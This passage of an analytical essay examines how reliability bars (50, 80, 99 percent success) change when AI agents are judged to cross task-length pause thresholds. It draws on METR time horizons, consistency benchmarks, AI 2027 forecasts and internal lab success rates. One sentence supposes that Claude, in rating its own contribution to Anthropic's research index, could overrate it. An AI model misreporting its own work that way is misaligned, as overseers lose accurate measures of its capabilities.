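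METR's data aren't enough to tell which curve is right. Hamilton found that the Weibull fitted better for seven models and the logistic for another seven, with a slight advantage for the logistic in a combined analysis. The two curves are almost identical at success rates between 20 and 80 percent, and Hamilton estimates that it could take more than 10,000 very easy tasks to distinguish them at that end of the range. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) fitted both a constant failure rate and a logistic curve to results on mathematical programming puzzles, and the two methods ranked the models in much the same order and gave horizons of similar size.

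Even with the right curve, a small error in the 80% horizon produces a large error in the 99% horizon. In the comments on *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a statistician who works with METR wrote that a different statistical model gave 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's for recent leading models. If the imaginary agent's 80% horizon were 16 hours instead of eight, with the same 50% horizon, the logistic curve would put its 99% horizon at almost two hours instead of 12 minutes, about ten times as long.

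### Does the failure rate fall during a task?

Hamilton's result could mean that agents become steadier as they work, which would help on long tasks, but the same pattern can appear even when no agent becomes steadier.

Suppose an agent has a half-life of one hour on half of its tasks and ten hours on the other half, and its failure rate stays constant during each task. It completes about 72 percent of one-hour tasks. If all tasks had the same failure rate, it would complete about 51 percent at two hours and 26 percent at four. Instead it completes 56 and 41 percent, because by then most of its successes are on the easier kind of task. An analyst who saw only the averages would wrongly conclude that the failure rate falls as the agent works. Ord noted this possibility in a footnote in 2025.

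*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that the problem is general. If an agent's results follow a logistic curve and its 80% horizon is less than a quarter of its 50% horizon, its failure rate within each task could be falling, constant or rising. Researchers couldn't tell which from any amount of data on single attempts, so Hamilton's values of *k* don't establish that agents improve during a task.

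Repeated attempts at the same task show how much tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Zhao used METR's repeated runs to separate these differences from changes in the failure rate during a task, and found no clear case of the rate falling. In METR's older data, the rate seemed to rise for all five leading models. In the newer data, it seemed to rise for nine of ten models, but for none when Zhao used only tasks with measured human times, so the newer result is fragile.

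It also depends on the assumption that the first hour of a ten-hour task is as hard as a one-hour task. Zhao tested this with chains of simple arithmetic, in which a model multiplies the previous result by one number and adds another. A small open model, Qwen3-8B, attempted 100 chains eight times each. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 attempts when the chain ended there, and in 573 of 800 when the same 24 steps were followed by 24 more. Most of the difference came from the longer lists of numbers in the instructions. A second model, gpt-oss-20b, did worse on the first 48 steps when the chain had 96.

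A long task can therefore be harder from the beginning, perhaps because the agent has more to keep track of. METR records only whether the agent succeeded at the end, and usually we can't tell from such data whether an agent becomes more likely to fail as it proceeds or finds long tasks harder throughout. Arithmetic chains are very different from software projects, so the size of the effect probably doesn't carry over to them.

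More realistic tasks also become disproportionately hard as they get longer. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) collected more than 3,100 runs of agents based on GPT-5 and Claude 4 models for *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*. The agents used websites, operating systems and databases, or controlled a simulated robot. The researchers gradually lengthened the tasks, either by inserting stages or by combining several tasks into one.

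If each added stage had the same chance of ending the attempt, the first additions would reduce success by the most percentage points. With an 80 percent chance of passing each stage, for example, overall success would fall from 80 to 64 to 51 percent. Wang and colleagues instead found that success held up or declined gradually at first and then dropped sharply. The drop came after very few added stages for websites and the robot, and later for operating systems and databases. METR's charts have a similar shape, but this is partly due to their logarithmic scale, on which even a constant failure rate looks like an S-curve.

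Bad plans and forgotten instructions also became more important causes of failure on longer tasks. One agent set a filter to show only new products, then put a refurbished one in the basket many steps later, although the instruction was still in its context. Such errors could plausibly explain why failure rates rise with length. However, the researchers measured length in stages, not in the time a human would need, and later stages may have been harder. Their results are evidence against extrapolating smoothly to much longer tasks, but they don't provide a curve to replace METR's.

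### Half the tasks or half the attempts?

All these curves describe averages, so they can't distinguish an agent that always completes the same half of the tasks from one that completes every task half the time. GPT-5 was in between. METR found that, of the tasks near its 50% horizon, GPT-5 always completed about a third, never completed about a third, and sometimes completed the rest.

Two measures separate these cases. Pass@*k* is the probability that at least one of *k* attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^*k* is the probability that all *k* succeed. If attempts are independent and have the same success rate *p*, then, as *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) sets out:

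pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

pass^*k* = *p*^*k*

A real agent's *p* differs between tasks, so evaluators have to apply these formulas to each task and then average the results. All three imaginary agents below have an average success rate of 50 percent.

| Agent | At least one success in four | Four successes in four |
|---|---|---|
| Completes half the tasks every time | 50 percent | 50 percent |
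| Completes every task half the time | 94 percent | 6 percent |
| Always, never and sometimes in equal thirds | 65 percent | 35 percent |

The bottom row assumes the agent succeeds half the time on the tasks where its results vary. A lab that can recognise a good result would prefer an agent that completes every task half the time, because it can try again after a failure. If the lab has to trust each result, it would prefer an agent that always completes the same half of the tasks, provided it knows which half.

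METR's data fall between what we would expect from independent attempts and from an agent that either always or never solves a given task. Zhao cites an analysis by Merlet Echavarría of the task length at which an agent has an even chance of succeeding four times in a row. On average, this length was about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon. It would be four times shorter if all tasks of the same length were equally hard and the failure rate were constant, because completing four one-hour tasks would then be as hard as completing one four-hour task. It would be no shorter if every task were either always or never solvable.

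Requiring four successes in a row shortens the horizon by a factor of about 2.3, while requiring an 80 percent success rate on single attempts shortens it by a factor of four to six. The four-in-a-row requirement is weaker here because an agent can meet it on half of the tasks by being consistent on that half, but to average 80 percent it must also succeed on many of the others.

The simple formula can be very misleading. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) cites an older result in which GPT-4o succeeded on 61 percent of single attempts in a test of simulated customer service, but on all eight attempts at only 25 percent of tasks. If every task had a 61 percent success rate, the agent would succeed eight times in a row only 2 percent of the time (0.61⁸). The actual figure was higher because the agent was dependable on some tasks and unreliable on many others.

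Newer agents' results also vary between attempts at the same task, at least on hard tasks. *ORAgentBench* (2026) gave DeepSeek-V4-Pro three attempts at each of 107 problems in operations research, the mathematics of planning and scheduling. The agent solved 47 problems at least once but only 14 all three times. In one group of 34 problems, it solved 11 at least once and only one all three times. Across all 107 problems, the agent's score is more than three times as high if one success in three attempts is enough than if all three must succeed.

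It is less clear whether consistency improves as quickly as ability. For *New Paper: Towards a science of AI agent reliability*, from AI as Normal Technology, researchers ran agents five times per task, with reworded instructions, on general assistant questions and simulated customer service. Over 18 months, accuracy improved substantially but reliability only modestly. Princeton HAL, which tracks these measures, reports that agents choose similar kinds of action on each attempt but carry them out in different orders. By contrast, METR's 80% horizons have grown about as fast as its 50% horizons. The two findings are based on different tasks and definitions of reliability, so neither refutes the other.

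### Sixteen successes in a row

The largest recent test of consistency, *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), uses questions that take people about a minute. It has 136 groups of four closely related questions, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one screening model got it wrong, and a group only if at least three of four people solved its original question. They then asked each of 18 models every question six times, without tools.

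Kelly and colleagues' strictest score is the probability that a model answers all four questions in a group correctly four times each, which takes 16 successes. They estimate it from the six attempts at each question. If one of the six fails, only five of the 15 ways to choose four attempts avoid the failure, so the score for that question falls from 1 to a third.

| Model | One attempt | All 16 attempts |
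|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8 percent | 92.4 percent |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3 percent | 86.9 percent |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8 percent | 85.8 percent |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8 percent | 83.4 percent |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6 percent | 80.5 percent |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7 percent | 18.6 percent |

The top five averaged 85.8 percent on the strict score. For every model in the table, this score is far higher than it would be if failures were independent. GPT-6.2 Astra's mistakes, for example, were concentrated on a few questions that it almost always got wrong. If they had been random, its 97.8 percent success rate per attempt would have given it 16 correct answers in a row only 70 percent of the time. It answered 97.9 percent of questions correctly at least once in four attempts and 97.5 percent all four times, so its answers hardly varied. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's figures were 83.6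 and 52.6 percent. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall from a perfect score came from questions that a model always got wrong, and half from questions it got wrong only some of the time.

Letting models reason for longer mostly made them more consistent. Claude Sonnet 5.5's strict score rose from 35 percent at its lowest setting to 68 percent at its highest, although at both settings it answered at least one version correctly in nearly every group. Small changes to a question also affected whether models got it right. In one group about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version, while few failed the other three. An agent can therefore seem to always or never solve a task depending on which version the evaluator chose.

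These results suggest that METR's curve may overstate success on very short tasks. For an agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours, about the length of software task that GPT-6 Astra can finish, each of the three curves in the earlier table predicts more than 99.7 percent success on one-minute tasks, but Astra got only 96.8 percent of these one-minute questions right. The comparison is unfair because Kelly and colleagues selected questions that had defeated earlier models, and because 73 percent of all wrong answers came from misreading images, while METR's tasks rarely require reading images at all. Still, all three curves approach 100 percent success as tasks get shorter. If an agent failed 2 percent of tasks however short they were, it would have no 99% horizon, and broken tasks can have the same effect.

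Human testers also made mistakes, getting 90.8 percent of the original questions right even after Kelly and colleagues had removed the ones that people found hardest. Each of the 12 best models scored higher than that on a single attempt. The testers didn't answer each question four times, so there is no human score to compare with the models' 86 percent.

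## How far does the reliability bar move the crossing date?

The *crossing date* is the date a measured quantity first reaches the threshold. Suppose a company has promised to pause when agents can do 40-hour tasks, and the best agent's 50% horizon has just reached 40 hours. GPT-6 Astra's 50% horizon was roughly this long in September 2026. If the best agent's 80% horizon is a fifth as long, or eight hours, it still has to grow fivefold to reach 40 hours.

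### The delay formula

Let *d* be the doubling time and *r* the ratio between the two horizons. After *t* months, the 80% horizon has grown by a factor of 2^(*t* ÷ *d*), and it reaches the threshold when that factor equals *r*:

2^(*t* ÷ *d*) = *r*, so *t* = *d* × log₂ *r*

The number of doublings needed is the base-2 logarithm of the growth factor, so growing fourfold takes two doublings and growing fivefold takes 2.32. If fivefold growth is needed, the agent crosses the 80 percent bar 8.4 months after the 50 percent bar at METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months. At the 2019 to 2025 long-run doubling time of seven months, the gap is 16 months.

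To estimate the delay for 99% reliability, we also need a curve relating success rate to task length. If the 80% horizon is a fifth of the 50% horizon, METR's logistic curve puts the 99% horizon at about 1/207 of the 50% horizon. The 99% horizon needs 7.7 doublings to grow by that factor, which takes 28 months at the faster rate. The table gives the delay after the 50% crossing for several ratios of the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon, including the 5.5 that METR measured for GPT-5 in August 2025.

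| Ratio of 50% to 80% horizon | 80 percent bar, doubling in 3.6 months | 80 percent bar, doubling in 7 months | 99 percent bar, doubling in 3.6 months | 99 percent bar, doubling in 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7.2 months | 14 months | 24 months | 46 months |
| 5 | 8.4 months | 16 months | 28 months | 54 months |
| 5.5 (GPT-5) | 8.9 months | 17 months | 29 months | 57 months |
| 6 | 9.3 months | 18 months | 31 months | 60 months |

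With a ratio of 5 and a start in September 2026, the 80 percent crossing would come in about May 2027 at the faster rate or January 2028 at the slower one. The 99 percent crossing would come in about January 2029 or March 2031. Going from 99 to 99.9 percent would add 14 months even at the faster rate.

The length of the threshold doesn't appear in the formula. As long as both horizons grow at the same rate, raising the reliability bar from 50 to 80 percent delays the crossing date by 8.4 months, whether the threshold is 40 hours or two months.

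The formula also makes the crossing date less sensitive to errors than the horizon is. A constant failure rate and the Weibull curve give 99% horizons that differ almost sixfold, but the corresponding delays are 22 and 31 months, because each factor of two in the horizon moves the date by only one doubling time.

On these assumptions, when the 80% horizon reaches 40 hours, the 50% horizon will be 200 hours, or five working weeks. When the 99% horizon reaches 40 hours, the 50% horizon will be about 8,300 hours, or more than four working years. A company that waited for 99% reliability on week-long tasks would therefore wait until agents could also complete about half of four-year projects.

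### Which doubling time?

The delay depends on how fast the horizon grows after the 50 percent crossing, so calculating it from a past doubling time is a guess. *METR Time Horizons* predicted in early 2026 that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027. It argued that companies had been rapidly scaling up reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts, and could not keep doing so once this training used a large share of their computing power. METR's November doubling time of 3.6 months shows no slowdown yet.

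Changes in the growth rate have already moved crossing dates by more than choosing 80 percent reliability over 50 percent would. In 2025, Kwa and colleagues extrapolated that the 50 percent horizon would pass one working month (167 hours) between mid-2028 and mid-2031. Starting from 40 hours in September 2026, a horizon growing at the faster rate would reach 167 hours in about April 2027, over a year before the early end of that range.

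### Are the two horizons growing apart?

Kwa and colleagues found nearly identical doubling times for the 50% and 80% time horizons, and METR still described the two trends as "very similar" on a page it updated in May 2026. Some readers of METR's charts disagreed. One commenter on *METR Time Horizons* thought the 80% horizon had stagnated after GPT-4, risen quickly as companies scaled up reinforcement learning, and returned to its earlier slope after o3. Another called this a big break from when the two horizons had moved together.

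In METR's 2025 figures, the 80% horizon also grew more slowly than the 50% horizon. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February and GPT-5 in August, the best 50% horizon rose from 59 to 137 minutes, which implies a doubling time of about 4.5 months. The 80% horizon rose from 15 to 25 minutes, which implies a doubling time of 7.4 months. But this comparison depends heavily on GPT-5's result. If its 80% horizon had been 35 minutes rather than 25, the two horizons would have grown equally fast, and METR's estimates for individual models have often been off by more than that.

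Claude Opus 4.6 seems to provide stronger evidence. While people were excited about its 50% horizon, a commenter noted that its 80% horizon lay on a straight line through those of o3 and GPT-5.2. o3 had an 80% horizon of 20 minutes in April 2025. If the 80% horizon then returned to its old doubling time of 204 days, it would have reached about 56 minutes by February 2026. The 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6's 50% horizon is 13 times that. If growth stayed that slow, models would reach a given horizon at 80% reliability about 25 months after reaching it at 50%.

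However, the 95% confidence interval that Cotra reports for the 50% horizon starts at 5.3 hours, which is only 5.7 times 56 minutes and so within the old range of four to six. The apparent break could therefore come entirely from an overestimate of the 50% horizon. Commenters also suggested this, and one wrote that some METR staff agreed and thought it applied to other recent models.

The reinforcement-learning explanation is less convincing on its own. If companies can't keep scaling up this training, both horizons should grow more slowly, but commenters saw no clear slowdown at 50 percent. Someone would have to explain why the training had stopped improving reliability while it kept extending the longest tasks an agent could sometimes do.

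The curve fitting might also have widened the gap between the two figures. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) points out that a model that gets worse at some group of tasks can have a longer reported horizon as a result. For example, a few failures on very short tasks can flatten the fitted curve, which lowers the 80% horizon and may raise the 50% horizon.

Nguyen and Fithian's results give a reason to expect the gap to narrow. The 80% horizons of 2025 were in the flat part of their curve, between two and 30 minutes, while the 50% horizons were above it. Once both are above 30 minutes, the same difference in ability should produce a smaller ratio between the two horizons. This is only an inference from their curve, and it assumes that difficulty keeps rising steadily on much longer tasks.

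The evidence for a lasting divergence between the 50% and 80% horizons is weak, but the consequences would be large. Suppose the 50% horizon starts at 40 hours and doubles every 3.6 months, while the 80% horizon starts at eight hours and doubles every seven months.

| Threshold | Reached at 50 percent | Reached at 80 percent | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 hours | Now | In 16 months | 16 months |
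| Two months (350 hours) | In 11 months | In 38 months | 27 months |

The delay now grows with the length of the task instead of being the same for every threshold, so whether the two trends have split matters more when the threshold is high.

### Why AI 2027 used 80 percent

Forecasters must choose a reliability bar to turn METR's trend into a date. *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress published in April 2025, relied on a forecast of when a company would have a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer does, but much faster and more cheaply. In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) set the bar for a superhuman coder at 80 percent and called the choice "highly uncertain".

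Lifland and Jurkovic saw reasons to set the bar both below and above 80 percent. An AI whose skills were as evenly spread as those of human engineers might need to succeed slightly less than half the time, partly because METR's human times leave out everyone who failed, so people of the same skill would often miss them. But AI systems in 2025 were much more uneven than people, and for them the bar might have to be above 90 percent. Lifland and Jurkovic expected a superhuman coder to be less uneven than those systems. They also liked 80 percent because METR already published figures for it.

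They disagreed far more about task length. Jurkovic's median requirement was an 80 percent horizon of 1.5 working months, while Lifland's was ten years, with an 80 percent interval from one month to 1,200 years. Lifland thought six months would be enough on real work, but raised the figure because METR's tasks are tidier than real ones and its human testers weren't the best engineers at an AI company. His interval spans about 14 doublings, whereas going from a 50 percent bar to a 99 percent bar takes about eight.

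The forecast doesn't include uncertainty about the reliability bar, because Lifland and Jurkovic reasoned that they could express a different bar as a different task length. That holds if the ratios between horizons stay constant. In that case, an agent whose 50% horizon reaches 40 hours also reaches eight hours at 80% and 12 minutes at 99% on the same day. The substitution stops working if the 80% horizon grows more slowly than the 50% horizon.

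We can estimate how much a different reliability bar would have changed their dates by using Jurkovic's requirement of 1.5 working months, or 240 hours, and their initial doubling time of 4.5 months. The trend starts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's time horizon, which is 15 minutes at 80 percent reliability and 59 minutes at 50 percent.

| Growth | Time to reach 240 hours at 80 percent | Time to reach 240 hours at 50 percent | Difference |
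|---|---|---|---|
| Every doubling takes 4.5 months | 45 months | 36 months | 9 months |
| Each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the last | 29 months | 25 months | 4 months |

The second row follows their "superexponential" case, which they gave a 40 to 45 percent probability. The reliability bar matters less in this case because the last few doublings happen quickly. Neither row includes their other adjustments, such as the time needed to make the AI faster and cheaper.

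Checking the *AI 2027* forecast against actual results also requires using the same reliability bar. Its superexponential line reached an 80% horizon of four hours by the end of 2025. After tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, posted GPT-5's 80% horizon of 25 minutes, a commenter called it strong evidence against that line. Claude Opus 4.5 then came out with a 50% horizon of almost five hours. Anyone who compared that figure with the 80% line would have wrongly concluded that the forecast was on schedule.

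### Later forecasts moved away from time horizons

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, kept the 80 percent bar in its December 2025 model but introduced a new milestone, an "Automated Coder" that could replace a project's entire coding staff. Its median date for the old milestone, a superhuman coder, became about five years later, mostly because the group had changed how it modelled AI's contribution to research. About 0.6 years of that delay came from the 80 percent horizon growing more slowly than the group had expected. The group acknowledged that looking only at 80 percent meant ignoring Opus 4.5's strong result at 50 percent, so a forecaster who used the 50 percent bar would have had less reason to choose a later date.

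Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the group's forecasters, wondered in the same post whether an Automated Coder would need an 80% horizon of one month or 100 years. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), he reduced his median requirement from three years to one because Opus 4.6 was so impressive. At his new doubling time of four months, this change alone brings the milestone forward by about six months. On a logistic curve with a ratio of 5, the change is equivalent to keeping the three-year requirement and lowering the reliability bar from 80% to about 61%. His median date moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because of the faster doubling time.

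Other assumptions can move the date much more than the reliability bar does. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) criticised the group's model for being extremely sensitive to one number, which controls whether successive doublings get easier. Changing it could move the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. (The 99 percent in METR's title is a share of research work, not a success rate.) The effect of raising the reliability bar from 80 to 99 percent looks modest next to that 21-year range, although it would also be larger if doublings got harder.

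By August, the group had largely lost confidence in converting time horizons into milestones. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it was unclear what time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does. They added two methods, one based on AI company revenue and the other on "coding uplift", how much AI speeds up a company's engineers. The AI Futures Project gave uplift the most weight because it was less uncertain about the level of uplift an Automated Coder would require. All three methods gave similar dates.

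The simple extrapolations that Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) list in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* don't use a time horizon at a stated success rate. Their November forecast, based partly on data from inside Anthropic, is that an AI able to replace a company's human researchers will probably arrive in 2027. Measuring speed-up doesn't require choosing a reliability bar, because the measure already includes the time engineers lose to failed attempts. But like Anthropic's acceleration threshold, it doesn't show how often an agent succeeds without help.

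### Agreeing on the data

Suppose three officials must apply a rule that development must pause when AI "can complete a week of research engineering without human help". They all accept that the best agent's 50% horizon is 40 hours and its 80% horizon is eight hours. The first thinks an agent "can" do a task if it has an even chance of completing it, and says the threshold has been crossed. The second requires 80% reliability and expects to wait eight months. The third requires 99%, reasoning that we wouldn't say a bridge can carry a lorry if it collapsed one time in five, and expects to wait more than two years.

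Further tests won't settle this, because the officials disagree about what the rule means. The uncertainty over Opus 4.6 was different, since a better set of tasks would have narrowed the range. In a real dispute the two problems would probably occur together, and an official who disliked a pause could blame the data when they really wanted a higher reliability bar.

For some kinds of work, the officials' crossing dates would be even further apart. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicts that by the end of 2026 AI will have a 50% horizon of years to decades on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. It predicts a 90% horizon of more like hours or days on the same tasks, depending heavily on the exact mix. If the 50% horizon were one working year (2,000 hours) and the 90% horizon two working days (16 hours), the ratio between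 them would be 125. On a logistic curve with a 50-to-80 ratio of 5, it would be about 13. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, the higher ratio would put the 90% crossing 25 months after the 50% crossing, rather than 13 months.

A rule that gives a task length but no success rate lets whoever applies it choose the rate. Under the current company frameworks, that is usually the company's own leadership. From the same test results, they could announce that the company's agents do a week's work, using a 50 percent success rate, and then say that the agents haven't reached the pause threshold, using a 99 percent rate.

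## What do success rates look like in real research work?

METR's time horizons come from test tasks that software can score. In November 2026, OpenAI published success rates for tasks that its researchers had given to agents. The rates are far lower than METR's results would suggest.

### What OpenAI's agents finish alone

EconoTimes reports the estimated share of tasks that agents completed without human intervention:

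| Human task time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23 percent | 46 percent |
| Four to eight hours | 13 percent | 35 percent |

By October, agents were doing better on four-to-eight-hour tasks than they had done in March on tasks half as long.

The task lengths are estimates, whereas METR times people on most of its tasks. In September, OpenAI used an AI agent to estimate the lengths and judge success. It updated the method in November, so the new rates aren't comparable with the September ones.

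Some of the remaining 54 percent of two-to-four-hour tasks succeeded after a person stepped in. The description of Udinmwen's TechRadar article treats such successes as failures when it says that agents "fail 75% of complex inference coding tasks". OpenAI reported that agents completed 25 percent of these tasks without help. In OpenAI's September data, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved an intervention. If that was still true in October, when agents completed 35 percent of such tasks alone, the total success rate would have been over 70 percent.

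That 25 percent was for writing the code that runs trained models for users ("inference and serving"). The unaided success rate for monitoring training runs for problems was 79 percent over the same period, August 1 to October 18. One possible reason is that monitoring takes a person a long time mainly because training runs are slow, while serving code has to be correct, fast and compatible with a large existing system. Tasks that take a person the same number of hours can therefore differ greatly in difficulty.

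Because of this gap, the overall rate also depends on which tasks researchers delegate. Suppose agents did only these two kinds of work and never got better at either. The overall success rate would be 30 percent if monitoring made up 10 percent of the tasks, and 46 percent if it made up 39 percent. OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed what they assigned, and The Rundown AI notes that better choices about what to delegate could explain part of the improvement.

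The bias could also go the other way, because researchers who come to trust agents may give them vaguer and riskier tasks of the same length, which would hide some of the progress. OpenAI could check for this bias by giving October's agents a sample of the tasks from March.

### What it means for Claude to "lead" a task

The Rundown AI reports that, by Anthropic's measure, Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. "Leading" a task means completing most of it from a broad prompt, under human supervision. The percentage is a share of all of Anthropic's AI research and development, including work that nobody gave to an agent.

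In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude diagnosed a broken data pipeline, repaired it, tested it and then asked an engineer whether to deploy the fix. Claude clearly led that task, but it didn't complete it unaided if approvals count as interventions.

The index weights tasks by human working time. If Claude leads eight one-hour tasks and a person leads one 24-hour task, Claude has led 89 percent of the tasks but only 25 percent of the work. This weighting stops a company from raising its score with many small jobs. The index also relies partly on ratings that Claude generates, so a model that overrated its own contribution would raise the score.

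The 26 percent is not a success rate, because the other 74 percent includes tasks on which Claude only assisted and tasks that no one offered it, as well as tasks it tried and failed to lead. The steep rise since February could partly reflect people giving Claude broad prompts more often, since it can't lead a task without one.

Anthropic's 26 percent and OpenAI's 46 percent could come from similar situations. If OpenAI's researchers delegated half of their work, measured in human hours, and agents completed 46 percent of that half alone, the agents would be doing 23 percent of all the work. This is only an illustration, since Claude may have had plenty of help on the tasks it led.

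### Naam's comparison with benchmarks

Google has released comparable data in the model card for Gemini 4 Argon, the document that describes the model's abilities and limits. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) uses the OpenAI and Google data to argue that benchmarks badly overstate what agents can do in real research.

Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Naam converts a model's ECI score into the time horizon the model would be expected to have in METR's tests, then compares this time horizon with the length of task at which agents inside the companies succeed 80 percent of the time.

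The conversion gives an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best model available on September 1. According to Naam, this is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's. These ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google.

Naam's main comparison gives smaller ratios because it matches each company's data to the benchmark results of corresponding models. The hours in the table assume that Naam used the same internal figures throughout.

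| Benchmark or forecast | Compared with OpenAI's 12 minutes | Compared with Google's 9 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Matched models | 33 times as long (6.6 hours) | 41 times as long (6.2 hours) |
| Best model on September 1 | 133 times as long (26.7 hours) | 177 times as long (26.7 hours) |
| *AI 2027* scenario | 111 times as long | 114 times as long |

The ratios for matched models are better supported. In METR's tests, GPT-6 Astra's 50% horizon was roughly a working week. If its 80% horizon is a fifth of that, it is about eight hours, or 40 times OpenAI's 12 minutes. The 26.7-hour figure is more than three times this estimate and depends on converting an index of many different benchmarks into hours.

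### Checking the 12 minutes

We can check Naam's figure for OpenAI by fitting METR's logistic curve to the two success rates for October. This requires treating each group of tasks as having a single length, for which 2.8 and 5.7 hours are the midpoints on a logarithmic scale. The odds of success are 0.46 ÷ 0.54 = 0.85 at the shorter length and 0.35 ÷ 0.65 = 0.54 at the longer one. They fall by a factor of 1.58 when the length doubles, so the slope, β, is log₂ 1.58 = 0.66. The curve then gives:

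50% horizon = 2.8 × 0.85^(1 ÷ 0.66) ≈ 2.2 hours

80% horizon = 2.2 ÷ 4^(1 ÷ 0.66) ≈ 16 minutes

This is close to Naam's 12 minutes, so the order of magnitude follows from OpenAI's own rates. But the calculation extends a curve from tasks of several hours down to tasks of a few minutes, and small errors in the rates change the result greatly. If the true rates were 44 and 37 percent instead of 46 and 35, the 80% horizon would be under four minutes. If they were 48 and 33 percent, it would be 34 minutes. Success rates for shorter tasks would narrow this range.

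The comparison needs no such extension at the task lengths OpenAI measured. An agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours and an 80% horizon of eight hours should succeed on about 91% of 2.8-hour tasks and 84% of 5.7-hour tasks. OpenAI's agents completed 46% of the shorter tasks and 35% of the longer ones without help. Some of the October tasks went to models weaker than Astra, but the difference is probably too large for that alone to explain it.

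The gap also depends on the required success rate. At 50 percent, METR's 40 hours is 18 times the 2.2 hours estimated from OpenAI's data. At 80 percent, the rate Naam used, METR's eight hours is about 29 times the 16 minutes from OpenAI's data.

Naam also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than either the METR trend or *AI 2027* would predict. Applying the same curve to OpenAI's March figures gives a similar result:

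| Estimated from OpenAI's rates | March | October | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 2.6-fold |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3-fold |

The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, not far from METR's 3.6 months. The 80% horizon barely changed, but the two-percentage-point error above is enough to hide a real doubling or produce a false one. Naam may be right that reliability on real work is improving slowly, but OpenAI's two groups of tasks aren't enough to show this.

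A 33-fold gap between the internal and benchmark horizons is about five doublings. If both horizons grew at METR's latest pace, models would cross a pause threshold of 40 hours at 80 percent reliability about 18 months later on OpenAI's real work than on benchmarks. If Naam is right that the gap is growing, the delay would be longer.

### Is the benchmark wrong, or is it measuring something else?

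Naam responds to three objections in an addendum, including that ECI may not be the ideal measure. That objection matters for the 26.7-hour figure, but much less for the matched comparison, because METR's own results give a similar ratio.

Another objection is that Naam uses little or no data from Anthropic, which may be far ahead. The Rundown AI reports that METR found Anthropic's models improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), but that is another benchmark result. The matched comparison is between how models do on benchmarks and how similar models do at work, so better models at Anthropic wouldn't explain the difference. Only Anthropic's own success rates on real tasks would show whether the gap is smaller there, and Naam calls on the company to publish them.

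The objection about impossible tasks is stronger. Researchers sometimes ask for things that can't be done, perhaps because a file is missing or an idea doesn't work, while METR tries to remove broken tasks from its suite. If 30 percent of the tasks at OpenAI were impossible, agents would have completed 66 percent of the feasible two-to-four-hour tasks and 50 percent of the feasible four-to-eight-hour ones. On the same curve, their 80% horizon for feasible tasks would be about 77 minutes instead of 16. This would account for nearly a factor of five, but nobody has shown that the true share is close to 30 percent.

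Knowing the project's context could account for at least as much. METR's human times are for someone new to the project, and on some of METR's own software repairs such people took five to 18 times as long as the maintainers. If OpenAI's estimates are for a researcher who knows the codebase, a 12-minute task there could take an outsider one to 3.6 hours. The agent often lacks this context too, since it may not know why a colleague wrote the code a certain way or which experiments have already failed.

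Task selection affects the gap in both directions. Naam points out that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks because evaluators need to score them mechanically. But OpenAI's researchers can choose what to delegate and may keep for themselves the tasks they expect agents to fail, which would raise the internal success rate and make the gap look too small. Random errors in OpenAI's estimates of task length would make the gap look too large, because they flatten the curve and so shorten the 80% horizon.

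METR's tests also don't let anyone interrupt the agent, while a researcher at OpenAI can step in out of impatience. A task the agent might have completed alone then counts as an assisted success. If agents would have completed 60 percent of tasks alone but researchers interrupted a quarter of those, the measured rate of unaided success would be 45 percent, about what OpenAI found for two-to-four-hour tasks.

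Finally, the standards for success differ. METR's software checks whether a result passes its tests, while a researcher may reject working code because it is hard to maintain. Errors can also come to light after a task seems finished, so a success rate measured too early can be too high. OpenAI released a set of mathematical results from an internal model on October 6, and The Rundown AI reports that it withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised 14 others.

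These differences could explain most of a 33-fold gap. A factor of five for context and almost five for impossible tasks would together account for a gap of about 23-fold. In that case, METR's charts could be accurate for METR's tasks, as METR intends, and Naam's title would be too strong. Naam's warning against reading benchmark hours as hours of work inside a lab is better supported. If a pause rule is about real research, evidence from real research should count for more, even though it is messier.

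Google's own assessment, the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), is also cautious. It concludes that there is "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" and that some components are becoming automated while humans remain involved. That could be true even if agents did very well on some tasks, because people would still have to do the rest.

### When software can't score the result

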